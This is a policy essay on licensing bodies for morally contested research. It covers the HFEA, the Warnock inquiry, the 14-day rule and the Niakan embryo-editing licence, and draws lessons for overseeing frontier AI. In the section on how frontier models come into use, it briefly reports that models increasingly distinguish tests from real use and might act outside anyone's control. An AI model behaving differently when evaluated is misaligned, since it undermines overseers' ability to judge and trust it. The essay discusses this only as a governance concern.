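# Licensing bodies for morally contested research, and what they offer the oversight of frontier AI

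## What is a licensing body for contested research, and why set one up?

A standing licensing body is a permanent public body set up by law, and a given activity is illegal without its permission. Governments license many ordinary businesses, such as taxis and pubs, and also a few kinds of research that a good part of the public thinks wrong or dangerous. The best-known research licensing body is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which has licensed fertility clinics and human embryo research in the UK since 1991. Britain also licenses experiments on animals, and both Britain and the United States license nuclear reactors. Some people who worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have proposed licensing its developers too. Whether the older systems are a good precedent depends on how they work and whether they won the public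 acceptance their admirers credit them with.

### Forbidden unless permitted

Under a licensing system, Parliament forbids an activity to everyone, and a licensing body then lifts the prohibition for particular applicants on particular terms. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, nobody may create, keep or use a human embryo in the laboratory "except in pursuance of a licence". The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* likewise forbids anyone to use a site to install or operate a reactor without a licence for that site.

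The 1990 Act, as it first came into force, also listed things that no licence could authorise. One was putting a human embryo into an animal. Another was keeping a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak (the faint line of cells that marks where the body's axis will form), whichever came first. This is known as the 14-day rule. A prohibition of this sort is a statutory limit, which Parliament sets in the Act itself and the licensing body cannot waive, however good the science. The HFEA decides cases within these limits.

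In *Licensing as a Tool of Regulation and Governance*, Colin Scott, a scholar of regulation at University College Dublin, divides a typical licensing regime into four parts: an application, which lets the state choose who may enter; conditions attached to the licence; monitoring; and sanctions. The heaviest sanction is revoking the licence, which Scott ranks above criminal prosecution because a company can usually go on trading after a conviction but cannot after losing a compulsory licence. Because inspectors can threaten revocation, they can do most of their work through advice and warnings.

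Some alternatives are lighter than a full licence. If a government only wants to know who is doing what and where, a register is enough. Under what Scott calls negative licensing, anyone may start work without permission, and the authority steps in only to remove those who are unfit, as Britain did with estate agents from 1979. A full licence is more burdensome because someone must judge every application before work can begin. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises mostly rich countries on policy, calls it a "go or don't go" process and wants governments to use it sparingly.

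### The alternatives

A government can also ban the research, leave it alone, attach conditions to public funding, or let the researchers regulate themselves.

A ban suits an activity that few people will miss, such as testing finished household products on animals, which Britain bans according to the Home Office's *Research and testing using animals*. Where people badly want to do something, a ban may only lead them to do it in secret. Mary Warnock, the philosopher who chaired the government inquiry that led to the HFEA, made this argument in a lecture of the mid-1980s, *Law and the Pursuit of Knowledge*, with Prohibition as her example. She had a practical reason to make it, because a bill to restrict embryo research had just run out of time in the Commons, and she thought it would otherwise have passed by a large majority. Scientists who accepted licences were therefore giving up a freedom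 they already risked losing.

Embryo research was nevertheless legally unrestricted in Britain at the time, because no statute covered it. Warnock (1985) reported in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* that hardly anyone wanted it to stay that way. The public wanted to be sure that no "nameless horrors" were going on in laboratories. The scientists wanted to work without the threat of private prosecutions or disruption by objectors, and many wanted somebody else to share the burden of deciding what was acceptable. Robert Edwards, one of the pioneers of in vitro fertilisation, would have liked to study embryos for up to thirty days but had never gone beyond nine, and he asked Parliament to set limits. Warnock's own scheme was at stake, and she was lecturing to defenders of research, but the scientists' motive is easy to believe, since a licence would protect them as well as restrain them.

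Conditions on funding are gentler. A state can refuse to fund research that breaks its rules, and Warnock thought public money gave the public a right to an agreed policy. But the conditions bind only those who take the money. A private clinic can ignore them, and so can an AI company with its own investors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, estimates that building a leading general-purpose AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies are putting hundreds of billions into the infrastructure.

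The remaining option is self-regulation, which British embryo researchers were already practising under voluntary guidelines from the Medical Research Council, a public funder of science. Warnock's committee thought these guidelines were not enough, because rules that scientists make for themselves do little to reassure people who distrust scientists. Self-regulation can work better where the government is ready to legislate if it fails, and Scott gives advertising as an example. Frontier AI has relied heavily on self-regulation. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk management in the industry as still largely voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn parts of it into law.

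### Wrong in itself, or dangerous to others

People object to embryo research and to nuclear power for different reasons. Opponents of embryo research think it wrong to destroy a human embryo for someone else's benefit, even if the experiment goes perfectly. People who oppose a nuclear power station fear that it will fail and hurt those around it, and usually don't object to splitting atoms in itself.

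Warnock's committee found that facts did little to settle the objection to embryo research. Eggs and sperm are alive too, so asking when life begins, as many witnesses did, could not show how an embryo should be treated. Others asked whether the embryo is a person. Warnock replied that this only looks like a question of fact. There are criteria for telling a yellow wagtail from a grey one, but none for telling a person from a non-person until law or morality has decided whom to protect. Counting pleasures and pains didn't help either. An early embryo feels nothing, so that method clearly favours research, but it would also let a scientist keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which nobody would tolerate. The majority settled on a limit of fourteen days, and Warnock admitted that the choice rested on intuition and perhaps sentiment. Some members held that even the earliest embryo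 deserved full protection, and no further experiment could have changed their minds.

Such a dispute needs a moral settlement, which is a rule that people with a recognised right to decide have made for everyone, and that the losing side can live under. It helps if the rule is definite. It also helps if the researchers do not make the decision alone, which is why the committee wanted the licensing body to include lay members, people who do not work in the regulated field.

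Fear of an accident calls for proof of safety instead, because it rests on a prediction that evidence can support or undermine. Britain's nuclear regulator therefore requires the applicant to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Engineers can examine it and find the weak step. A committee of lay members cannot settle by vote whether a pressure vessel will hold. Even a flawless safety case, however, would not answer someone who objects to embryo research because they think the embryo has a right to life.

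Real disputes mix the two. Before licensing an animal experiment, the Home Office weighs the animals' expected suffering against the expected gains, a process called harm–benefit analysis. Vets can help judge how much a mouse will suffer, but not whether a new drug justifies the suffering. Nuclear regulation also requires a decision about how safe is safe enough, which engineering alone cannot settle. Opponents of embryo research often argued from consequences, saying that once a little was allowed, there would be no stopping. Warnock complained in her lecture that the committee members who opposed all embryo research relied mostly on this slippery-slope argument. A statutory limit at least partly answers it, because the licensing body has no power to change the limit.

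### The three systems

The HFEA came out of Warnock's inquiry of 1982–84. She recommended an independent statutory body with substantial lay representation, according to the government's summary in Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament. Today, according to the HFEA's *How we regulate*, a clinic or research centre can hold a licence for up to four years and must be inspected every two years. A licence committee reads the inspectors' report and can add conditions, suspend the licence or revoke it.

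Animal experiments have been regulated by law since 1876, and the current Act dates from 1986. The Home Office, a government department rather than an independent authority like the HFEA, grants the licences through a unit that also checks compliance. In Northern Ireland, the Department of Health does this. Work on living animals requires three kinds of licence before it can start: one for the place, one for the programme of work, and one for each person who carries out the procedures.

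The nuclear regulators are the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in Great Britain, which took over an existing licensing system in 2014, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the United States, which began work in 1975. They mainly license plants, not research. The three dozen entries on the map in ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) are mostly power stations, many of them closed, along with fuel works, submarine yards, weapons sites and waste stores. The NRC does cover research and test reactors, according to its *An Independent Regulatory Agency*, but federal nuclear research and development belongs to the Department of Energy. Nuclear licensing is therefore much more useful here for learning how to prove safety than for learning how to govern a line of inquiry.

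The American commission's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Critics saw a conflict of interest, and Congress split the agency in 1974, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* recounts. Every licensing body risks regulatory capture, the drift of a regulator towards serving the industry it regulates. This can happen even when the regulator has no duty to promote the industry, for instance when a profession licenses its own members and keeps newcomers out. Capture can also be hard to recognise. In January 2025 the NRC (2025) adopted a mission statement under which it protects the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. Critics of the industry may dislike the word, but Congress had ordered the revision, and following an instruction from elected legislators is different from drifting towards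 serving the industry.

### Legitimacy and its signs

A body is legitimate when people accept its right to decide, including people who dislike its decisions. This is different from being popular or being right. Warnock came close to this definition when she wrote that her committee hoped for a scheme to which, "whatever their mental reservations, everyone would be prepared to consent".

That was a hope, and the way to check whether a body has achieved it is to look at what people do. Opponents who accept its authority will answer consultations, lobby for amendments and go to court, when they might otherwise break into laboratories. Legislatures will renew its mandate when they have a real chance to end it. Cave (2023) notes in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)* that the HFEA has survived several proposals to abolish or merge it. Parliament also kept it when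 it revised the Act in 2008. Sarah Devaney, who chairs a working group on the 14-day rule, writes in *Regulate to Innovate* (2026) that the framework has lasted nearly four decades through repeated amendment, though she thinks new embryo science is now testing its credibility. Survival is decent evidence that a body is accepted, but legislatures also keep bodies out of inertia.

Public trust is another sign, which surveys can measure if people know enough about the body to have a view. The last sign is that researchers do not evade the rules by hiding their work or moving it abroad. This sign can mislead, because successful evasion is hard to see and researchers would have no reason to evade a regulator they had captured. Cooperation from the laboratories is stronger evidence when the body's opponents are cooperating too.

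### How a frontier AI model comes into use

Developers first collect and filter an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from this data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is its training compute. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers. Engineers also connect it to tools, filters and an interface. The company can then use the model internally before or without releasing it to the public, which is called internal deployment. It may later give outsiders access through a website or a paid connection, which it can monitor and shut off. Or it may publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and which it cannot recall.

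These stages overlap, and research is hard to separate from use. *Regulation of Technology* makes the same point about medicine, where every new treatment is also in some sense an experiment. In AI, the overlap is greatest inside the companies. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe developers increasingly using highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of such use appeared to be absent. An embryo experiment has a laboratory, a named researcher and a fourteen-day limit, but it is less obvious when the developer of a frontier model should need permission.

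Most of the worry about frontier AI is about danger to others, as it is with a nuclear reactor. A model might help a novice make a biological weapon, find software flaws for criminals, or act outside anyone's control. It is natural to demand proof of safety, but that proof is hard to give. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. Test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

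Another part of the worry would remain even with a perfect safety case. The same report covers the loss of jobs, the weakening of people's own judgement, and the use of AI companions by tens of millions. Evidence matters to all of these, but some of the people who raise them also object to the kind of society they see coming. Warnock defended a ban on commercial surrogacy agencies on the grounds that people did not want to live in a society with a trade in pregnancies, and she did not claim to have calculated the harm. Someone who feels the same about handing human work and company over to machines has a moral objection that safety tests will not resolve.

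## How did Britain come to license embryo research?

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham in July 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. The press celebrated her birth, but the mood soured over the next few years, partly because IVF left clinics with spare embryos and nobody had settled what could be done with them. Parliament took until 1990 to decide, and for part of that time a ban on embryo research looked more likely than a licensing system.

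### The inquiry of 1982–84

Peers were calling for an inquiry by July 1982, and the government appointed one that month with Warnock in the chair. Abortion was the obvious danger to its work. Anti-abortion groups saw the regulation of IVF as a chance to overturn the Abortion Act of 1967, according to *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (2019), for which the sociologist Sarah Franklin used the committee's files. The terms of reference left abortion out, and Warnock held her members to them. That probably helped, since people who could never have agreed about abortion had a better chance of agreeing about embryos in a dish.

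The sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian. A health minister told the Lords that they reflected "a wide range of lay, professional and religious interests" (Hansard, 1984). Their senior scientist was Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist. They took evidence from nearly 300 organisations and specialists and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. The government never published this evidence. Hammond-Browning, in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (2015), examined the organisations' submissions but could not tell from the committee's report how much weight any of them had carried.

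Most of the letters sent to the inquiry were hostile. In November 1983, civil servants gave the members a tally of eight letters supporting IVF, 123 opposing IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objecting specifically to experiments on embryos. People who write to a government inquiry are not a representative sample of the public, and Warnock thought that those with the strongest views were the most vocal. Still, every member must have known that it would be hard to win support for allowing research.

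The report came out on 18 July 1984 with more than sixty recommendations. The new licensing body would cover fertility treatment as well as research, and each research project would need its own licence. Keeping an embryo beyond fourteen days would be a crime as well as a breach of the licence. The committee also wanted to make it a crime for agencies or doctors to provide surrogacy services, but did not want to criminalise the couples or the surrogate mothers.

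The members published their disagreements alongside the report. A minority wanted to license surrogacy, much as the whole committee wanted to license sperm donation. They were more divided over embryo research. Three members rejected all of it, as Cavaliere notes in *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (2017). Franklin counts seven dissenters, because another four objected to creating embryos specially for research, which the committee supported by only nine to seven. According to Warnock, even the members who wanted no research at all supported having a regulator. Their position was consistent, because fertility clinics would need inspecting whatever Parliament decided about research.

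### From what an embryo is to how to treat it

The committee began its argument by refusing to settle when life begins or whether an embryo is a person. Some people asked instead whether the embryo has rights. It had no legal rights, so they had to mean moral ones. But anyone who says that an embryo has a moral right to protection is already saying how people should treat it, so talk of rights adds nothing to the argument.

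So the committee's report went straight to the question of "how it is right to treat the human embryo", calling the answers to the older questions "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements". The New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2000) quotes this passage and calls it a fudge.

The committee then looked for something that people who disagreed about the embryo could still agree on, and thought it had found this in the wish for limits. "There must be some barriers that are not to be crossed," it wrote in the foreword to its report, and a society with none in matters of birth and death would be one "without moral scruples". Jackson, in *Regulating embryo models in the UK* (2024), reads this as the report's central point, that having some rules mattered more than their exact content. Warnock added the practical reason that even when moral opinion in a country is divided, a law has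 to be definite and bind everyone, including those who reject its basis.

This argument alone does not justify licensing, since a total ban is also a limit, and arguably a clearer one. To justify controlled research, the committee also needed to hold that the benefits were large, both for infertile couples and for families with inherited disease, and that destroying a very early embryo does little or no wrong. Warnock openly accepted the second premise in her 1985 account, where she wrote that up to fourteen days "the embryo did not count".

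The members of the Warnock committee who opposed all research argued that an embryo is potentially a human person and should have the same protection as actual persons. Warnock replied that an embryo will become a person only if someone puts it in a womb, and that an egg is a potential person in the same sense, given sperm, yet nobody mourns lost eggs. Her opponents answered that eggs are lost naturally, whereas a scientist who makes an embryo in order to destroy it acts deliberately. Warnock thought the scientist's motive was good, but her opponents thought it was what made the act wrong, and she admitted that the two views could not be reconciled. Nobody on the committee wanted unregulated research, so the choice was between controlled research and none.

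### Why fourteen days

In *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (2018), Chan traces the 14-day limit, which Britain later adopted, to a 1979 report by the Ethics Advisory Board of the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare. That report did not lead to a law on embryo research, whereas Britain's Warnock report did, as the Baker Institute (2022) points out.

Warnock's committee spent its entire meeting on 9 November 1983 on embryo research. In a paper for the committee, its civil servants listed three possible time limits: five or six days, when the embryo begins to implant in the womb; eleven or twelve days, when implantation finishes; or fourteen days. They also warned against basing the limit on how long a laboratory could keep an embryo alive, since better equipment would lengthen that time, so the members needed to base it on some difference in the embryo itself.

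McLaren supplied one. Most of the cells in the earliest embryo go on to form the placenta and membranes, and only a small cluster can become a foetus. The primitive streak appears in that cluster at about two weeks. Usually one streak appears, occasionally two do, which means twins, and sometimes none appears and no foetus develops. Before this stage, nobody can tell whether an embryo will become one individual, two or none. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, remembered this as the argument that persuaded most of the members. The report gave a second reason, about pain. The nervous system starts to develop at about seventeen days, so setting the limit a few days earlier left a margin of safety.

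Neither reason picks out the fourteenth day exactly, but Warnock also wanted a number because it would be harder to dispute than a stage of development. She told Franklin and a colleague in 2008 that a scientist might claim that some other stage mattered more, or that a particular embryo was developing slowly, whereas days could be counted on a calendar. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains that the Act uses both a stage and a number of days, treating the streak as having appeared by the end of fourteen days at the latest.

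The files and interviews give a more candid account than the report. In October 1983 Croft noted that Warnock personally had no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage, but recognised that public feeling required controls and probably a cut-off. Croft herself later called the justification for fourteen days "a bit tortuous". When the members settled on the number that December, some of them argued that scientists already widely regarded it as reasonable. Scientists had good reason to accept it, because nobody in the early 1980s could keep a human embryo alive for anything like fourteen days, and the limit therefore ruled out nothing they could then do. Laboratories did not reach the limit until 2016.

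### Six years without a law

The government asked for comments by the end of 1984. It moved quickly on surrogacy, banning commercial agencies in 1985. But it waited on embryo research, and opponents of the research acted first.

On 15 February 1985 MPs debated the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, a private member's bill from Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister then sitting as an Ulster Unionist. Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1985) opens that day with petitions. The MP who presented the last batch put the total at two million signatures, gathered in under two months, and called it the largest number since the Chartist petitions of the 1830s and 1840s. Powell's bill would have made it illegal to create or possess an IVF embryo except to enable a named woman to bear a child. A minister would have had to authorise each case, but could not have refused if two doctors applied.

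Powell described the "revulsion and repugnance" he felt on first reading Warnock's report. His case did not depend on religion or on any theory of when a human being begins, and he said he would argue the same way before an assembly of atheists. He also objected to licensing itself. He was indignant that the House might "surrender its judgment" to a group of people, however eminent, who would decide case by case whether something inherently repugnant should go ahead. This was a serious objection, and the committee had only a partial answer. Parliament would set the outer limit, but within that limit unelected people would permit what Powell thought wrong.

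MPs backed the bill by 238 votes to 66 before it ran out of time. Backbenchers tried again in 1986 and 1989 without success.

While the research continued, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority in 1985. It was later renamed the Interim Licensing Authority to signal that Parliament ought to replace it. The authority approved IVF clinics and research projects but had no legal power, so a scientist could ignore it without committing an offence. It was valuable partly because, by 1990, supporters of research could point to a working licensing system. Jo Richardson, the Labour MP who spoke first for their side, told the Commons that it had done "a fine job".

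The government consulted for a second time at the end of 1986 and published its plans the following year. It proposed to put two clauses before Parliament, one banning embryo research and the other allowing it under licence. Members would choose between them on a free vote, in which parties do not tell them how to vote. This let ministers bring in a bill without taking a side on its hardest question. It also meant that the losing side would have lost to Parliament rather than to the government or a committee of inquiry.

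### The vote of April 1990

The House of Lords considered the bill first and voted to allow embryo research. In the Commons, a small committee usually examines a bill in detail, but Sir Geoffrey Howe, the Leader of the House, arranged for every MP to be able to debate the research clause. He argued that a small committee could not reflect the range of opinion in the House on a matter of conscience (Hansard).

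The Health Secretary, Kenneth Clarke, opened the debate on 23 April 1990 by setting out both sides at length. According to Hansard (1990), he thought there was a gulf between them "that cannot be bridged", and then said he would vote for research. He took seriously the fear that the fourteen-day limit would soon be extended, or that parents would start choosing a child's sex. He answered that a strong licensing authority and a framework of law would prevent the worst.

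Much of the argument by then was about inherited disease. Doctors were learning to take a single cell from an IVF embryo, test it for a genetic disorder, and transfer only healthy embryos, so that couples at risk would not have to face an abortion later. Richardson told MPs that 36 organisations concerned with genetic conditions had joined forces to press the case for research. Opponents complained that this argument was misleading. Ann Winterton had pointed out in a motion tabled four days earlier, the House of Commons' *Human Fertilisation And Embryology Bill* (1990), that another part of the bill would permit such testing even if MPs banned research. Only nine MPs signed the motion, but the legal point looks sound. Researchers replied that the tests first had to be developed and improved, which meant trying new procedures on embryos that no responsible doctor would then put into a woman.

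The amendment to ban research lost by 366 votes to 195, according to *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*, a record by the campaign group The Christian Institute. The bill became law on 1 November 1990, and the HFEA took over licensing from the interim authority in August 1991.

### Consensus or campaign?

Britain had no consensus on embryo research in 1984 or 1985. The committee had split, the letters ran fifty to one against, and MPs voted by more than three to one for a ban. Admirers of this history nonetheless speak of a "Warnock Consensus", which *The 14 day rule and human embryo research*, a book by Franklin and Jackson, describes as a solid and enduring public acceptance that later allowed Parliament to approve other controversial work, such as stem cell research. Such acceptance may have developed after the 1985 vote.

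At the age of 94, Warnock said in an interview excerpted by BioEdge that the bill got through Parliament only because of the fourteen-day limit. The limit may well have been necessary, but it cannot have been enough, because it had already been proposed when MPs voted for Powell's bill.

Historians of the episode also point to organised persuasion between the two votes. The sociologist Michael Mulkay, whose account Hammond-Browning follows, credits a scientific community that united while its religious opponents quarrelled among themselves. Franklin admires the committee far more, but she too describes 1984 to 1990 as a period of almost constant lobbying by Warnock and McLaren. Richardson thanked the royal colleges and the researchers for material that MPs had received "in enormous quantities". She also thanked the Interim Licensing Authority, which two medical institutions had set up to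 license embryo research and which was briefing Parliament on whether that research should be legal. The briefing may have been perfectly accurate, but in sending it the Authority was not acting as a neutral referee.

The voting figures suggest that the campaign brought in new votes more than it converted old ones.

| | For a ban | Against a ban | Total voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1985 | 238 | 66 | 304 |
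| April 1990 | 195 | 366 | 561 |

Support for a ban fell by only 43 votes, while opposition to one rose by 300. Fewer than half the House had voted on Powell's bill in 1985, which came up on a Friday, when many MPs are away in their constituencies. When the rest of the House did vote, most favoured research. The low turnout in 1985 and the change in membership at the 1987 general election mean that these totals cannot show how many MPs switched sides. But the totals are hard to reconcile with the idea that the committee's reasoning won over a hostile Parliament.

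Critics also object to the term "pre-embryo", which supporters of research began using for the embryo before fourteen days. David Alton, a Liberal Democrat MP, told Richardson in the debate that the Warnock committee had never used the term and that someone had invented it since. She conceded that the committee had not used it, but said it helped her keep the stages of development clear. Franklin found in the files, however, that a paper circulated to the committee by October 1983 already used the phrase "pre-embryonic period", and that the distinction between the early ball of cells and "the embryo proper" appeared throughout the papers that led to the fourteen-day limit. The idea was therefore the committee's own, even if campaigners took up the word afterwards.

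The term "pre-embryo" has a basis in biology, since most of those early cells never become part of a foetus. But it also let people dismiss objections to embryo research without answering them, on the grounds that the thing in the dish was not yet an embryo. For this reason, Cavaliere treats it as a political term that marked off acceptable research from unacceptable. It is impossible to say how many votes it changed. Opponents were quick to challenge it, Clarke spoke plainly of embryos when he made his case for research, and the Act regulates the "embryo" from the start.

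### Was the reasoning any good?

Philosophers on both sides complained that the line was arbitrary, because an embryo of thirteen days hardly differs from one of fifteen. This is the weaker of their complaints, since laws often need an exact line through a gradual change, as with the voting age. Franklin similarly argues that a line can be arbitrary and still workable. She is more critical of the committee for presenting a social decision as a biological one, which she considers the weakest part of the settlement over the long run.

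The charge that the committee avoided the main question is harder to dismiss. Anyone who permits the destruction of embryos up to day fourteen is acting on a view of what those embryos are worth. Chan defends the limit as a policy compromise that implied no firm position on the embryo's moral status. That is a fair reading of the law but a less convincing account of the majority's reasons, given Warnock's remark that the early embryo did not count. The report also gave the embryo a "special status" that called for respect, which later critics found hard to reconcile with destroying it. Warnock came to agree with them, saying "You cannot respectfully pour something down the sink," a remark that Progress Educational Trust's *The 14 day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* quotes with approval.

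Some philosophers objected to the committee's whole method. John Harris thought it had given too much weight to people's feelings, which he believed deserve respect only if acting on them makes the world better, for instance by saving lives. Peter Singer and Deane Wells expected such committees to produce vague conclusions and wanted ethical experts on them instead. Warnock replied that nobody gives up a belief about birth and death because an expert says so, and that a panel of trained philosophers would have disagreed just as much. Cavaliere adds that the critics misunderstood the committee's job, which was to find terms on which research could keep the public's trust rather than to produce the most consistent moral theory.

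The 1990 debate gives this defence some support. Clarke told the House that he could name no single moment at which an individual human life begins. The old question would have left him unable to decide, but under the committee's question he and other undecided MPs could vote for licensed research without knowing when life begins. The committee's question did not help MPs who were certain that an embryo is an unborn child, because for them the two questions have the same answer.

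## How does an embryo research project get and keep its licence?

The HFEA licenses embryo research one project at a time, so a laboratory with two projects needs two licences. In 2015, for example, Kathy Niakan, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, applied to renew the licence for her stem cell project, which had been running since 2005. She also asked to add a new kind of experiment, disabling genes in human embryos with CRISPR/Cas9, a technique in which a short guide molecule steers a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. The HFEA agreed in early 2016. According to BioNews' *HFEA grants permission to genetically edit human embryos*, this was the first British licence to edit the genomes of human embryos, and until then only teams in China had done such editing.

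### What Niakan asked for

Niakan wanted to know which genes control the early split between the cells that can form a foetus and those that form the placenta and membranes. Her plans appear in the HFEA's *Licence Committee minutes* (2016), which include the inspectors' report. Much of what biologists knew came from mice, and her team had found genes that were active in the early human embryo but not in the mouse. Activity alone does not show that the embryo needs a gene, so a researcher has to disable the gene and see what goes wrong. Her first target was OCT4. Mouse embryos that lack their version of it never form the cluster of cells that gives rise to the foetus, but the gene seems to be active at different times in human embryos.

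Niakan was also the project's "person responsible", the individual who answers in law for the work under the licence. The HFEA has to be satisfied with this person's qualifications, experience and character, and the person cannot delegate the duty. Naming one scientist makes it harder for an institution to spread the blame when something goes wrong. But that person may lack the power to put things right. *Regulatory reform*, a 2022 HFEA discussion paper, raises this problem about clinics that belong to large groups.

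The embryos came from patients at two fertility clinics. Under HFEA's *Revised standard licence conditions* (2022), donors must receive information about the nature of the research before they consent. In Niakan's case the inspectors also checked that donors were not paid and could talk to someone not directly involved in their treatment. Patients who still hope for a baby may find it hard to refuse a request from the doctor treating them.

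### Reviewers and inspectors

The HFEA sent the application to two expert peer reviewers, and neither was satisfied at first. One doubted that Niakan could get enough normal embryos at the very early stage when she would need to edit them, and could not support the research. The other questioned whether her design kept the number of embryos to a minimum, why so few survived freezing and thawing, and whether the team had enough experience with the technique. There was also a suggestion that she use RNA interference instead, which blocks a gene's messages without cutting the DNA. Niakan answered both reviews in writing, and the HFEA sent her answers to the reviewers.

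Two inspectors visited the laboratory in October 2015. They checked the labels on the embryos, the storage records and the procedures for stopping every culture by day fourteen. They noticed an incubator without a lock in a room shared with other research groups, and Niakan promised not to use it until it had one. Their only formal finding was that the new experiments did not yet have approval from a research ethics committee, an independent panel that reviews studies involving people or their tissue.

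This was hardly Niakan's fault, because the ethics committee had told her to wait for the HFEA's decision, while the HFEA expected to see ethics approval first. The committee agreed to accept her application only after several conversations, and received it in December. A minister's answer to a parliamentary question, reprinted in UKPOL's *Robert Flello* (2016), confirmed that the HFEA can legally grant a research licence without ethics approval, although its guidance says that approval should already be in place.

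### The tests in the Act

An embryo project needs more than good science to get a licence. Schedule 2 of the 1990 Act, as Parliament amended it in 2008, lists the purposes that can justify embryo research:

- increasing knowledge about serious disease, or developing treatments for it
- increasing knowledge about the causes of congenital conditions
- promoting advances in the treatment of infertility
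- increasing knowledge about the causes of miscarriage
- developing more effective contraception
- developing ways to detect genetic abnormalities in embryos before implantation
- increasing knowledge about the development of embryos

The HFEA can license an activity only if it appears "necessary or desirable" for at least one of these purposes, or for gaining basic knowledge that might later help against serious disease. The words "or desirable" make this a fairly lenient standard. The Act is stricter about the use of embryos, which must be necessary for the research, so the HFEA must refuse a licence if the researchers could do the work without human embryos.

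The last purpose on the list weakens both requirements. Nearly any experiment on an embryo adds to knowledge of how embryos develop, and experiments on mice cannot establish what a gene does in a human embryo. The committee that considered Niakan's application found that she was studying gene products absent from mouse embryos at the same stage, and that stem cells could not reproduce everything that happens before implantation. These are good reasons, but similar ones could apply to many projects in basic human embryology. The necessity test is probably harder to pass when the aim is a treatment, because animals or stem cells may then serve just as well.

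The test could also become harder to pass as substitutes for embryos improve. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2023) noted that embryo models, which are embryo-like structures grown from stem cells, could affect the justification for some research the HFEA approves.

### The decision of January 2016

Four members of the HFEA, including a bishop, Lee Rayfield, sat as the licence committee on 14 January 2016. They applied the same tests to the renewal as they would have to a new project. A lawyer from an outside firm advised them that they were free to refuse, but would have a heightened duty to explain any departure from earlier decisions.

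The committee accepted that the first reviewer's worry about the supply of embryos raised a question about whether the research was feasible, but did not think feasibility should affect its decision. That is debatable, because an experiment that fails for lack of suitable embryos has used up some embryos for nothing, and it is hard to call that use necessary. The committee's better answer was that Niakan had planned the work in stages, had estimated how many embryos each stage would need, and would go on to the next stage only if the results justified it.

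The members judged that CRISPR/Cas9 was more likely to succeed than RNA interference, citing results from other studies. They found that the project served three of the statutory purposes: developing treatments for serious disease, increasing knowledge of embryo development, and advancing the treatment of infertility. The infertility purpose was new to this licence. For the two medical purposes, they relied on benefits that "may" come "in the long term". The Act's wording allows this, because a project can be desirable for developing a treatment without being likely to produce one soon.

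The committee renewed the licence for three years, on condition that none of the new work began until an ethics committee had approved it and the HFEA had seen evidence of that approval. It could instead have adjourned until the approval came through. The committee also asked to see the project's annual data itself, and required any later application for the project to come back to it. Niakan's licence covered only storing, keeping and using donated embryos, because she had not asked to create embryos for research, which the Act can also permit. The HFEA had no power to let her put an edited embryo into a woman, and it repeated in its announcement that doing so would be illegal.

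### Keeping the licence

Every research centre must report each January how many embryos each project created, used or disposed of the previous year, as HFEA reminds its licence holders in a newsletter. Over three years Niakan's laboratory received 736 embryos and thawed 367, but only 118 were good enough to use. The second reviewer had asked about the poor survival rate. HFEA inspectors raised this with a clinic that was donating the embryos and were satisfied that it had dealt with the problem.

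The same inspection report records that the project used 149 embryos in 2014 alone, which is more than the 118 usable ones over the whole three years. Perhaps the larger number includes embryos that did not survive thawing. The HFEA would need to define "used" more clearly before anyone could tell how many embryos British research consumes.

When a licence runs out, the researcher must apply again and the inspectors return. If the committee proposes to refuse or revoke a licence, the applicant can first put their case to seven people from outside the HFEA's board. The applicant can then ask a separate appeals committee, also with seven independent members, to reconsider. Appeals against a suspension go straight to the appeals committee. Most decisions take effect only after any appeal is over, which can take many months, but a suspension applies at once. HFEA's *Modernising fertility law*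 (2023) describes appeals as rare, but slow, expensive and similar to a court case.

### Who decides, and who pays

The Health Secretary appoints the fourteen members of the HFEA's board, normally for three-year terms and no more than two in a row. The board must include doctors, embryologists and researchers in the field, but they cannot form a majority or serve as chair or deputy chair. Nine of the fourteen members, including the chair, were lay members in the year to March 2026, according to the HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026).

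The present licence committee consists of seven board members and meets six times a year. It is responsible for all new research licences and the more complicated renewals. Another bishop, Graham James, chairs it. Panels of three HFEA staff handle routine inspection reports and changes to licences. Ministers choose the board members but have no formal say in whether a particular project goes ahead.

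The public can watch board meetings online and read the minutes of licensing decisions, but not the peer reviews. After the Niakan decision, David Alton, who had challenged supporters of research in the 1990 debate and was by then in the House of Lords, asked how often the HFEA had gone against all of its peer reviewers. The government replied, in an answer reprinted in UKPOL's *Lord Alton of Liverpool* (2016), that the HFEA publishes the inspection report and the minutes but no other information about an application. The minutes of the Niakan decision describe the reviewers' objections in some detail. They also record that the committee took the second reviewer to be ultimately supportive, but outsiders cannot check that interpretation.

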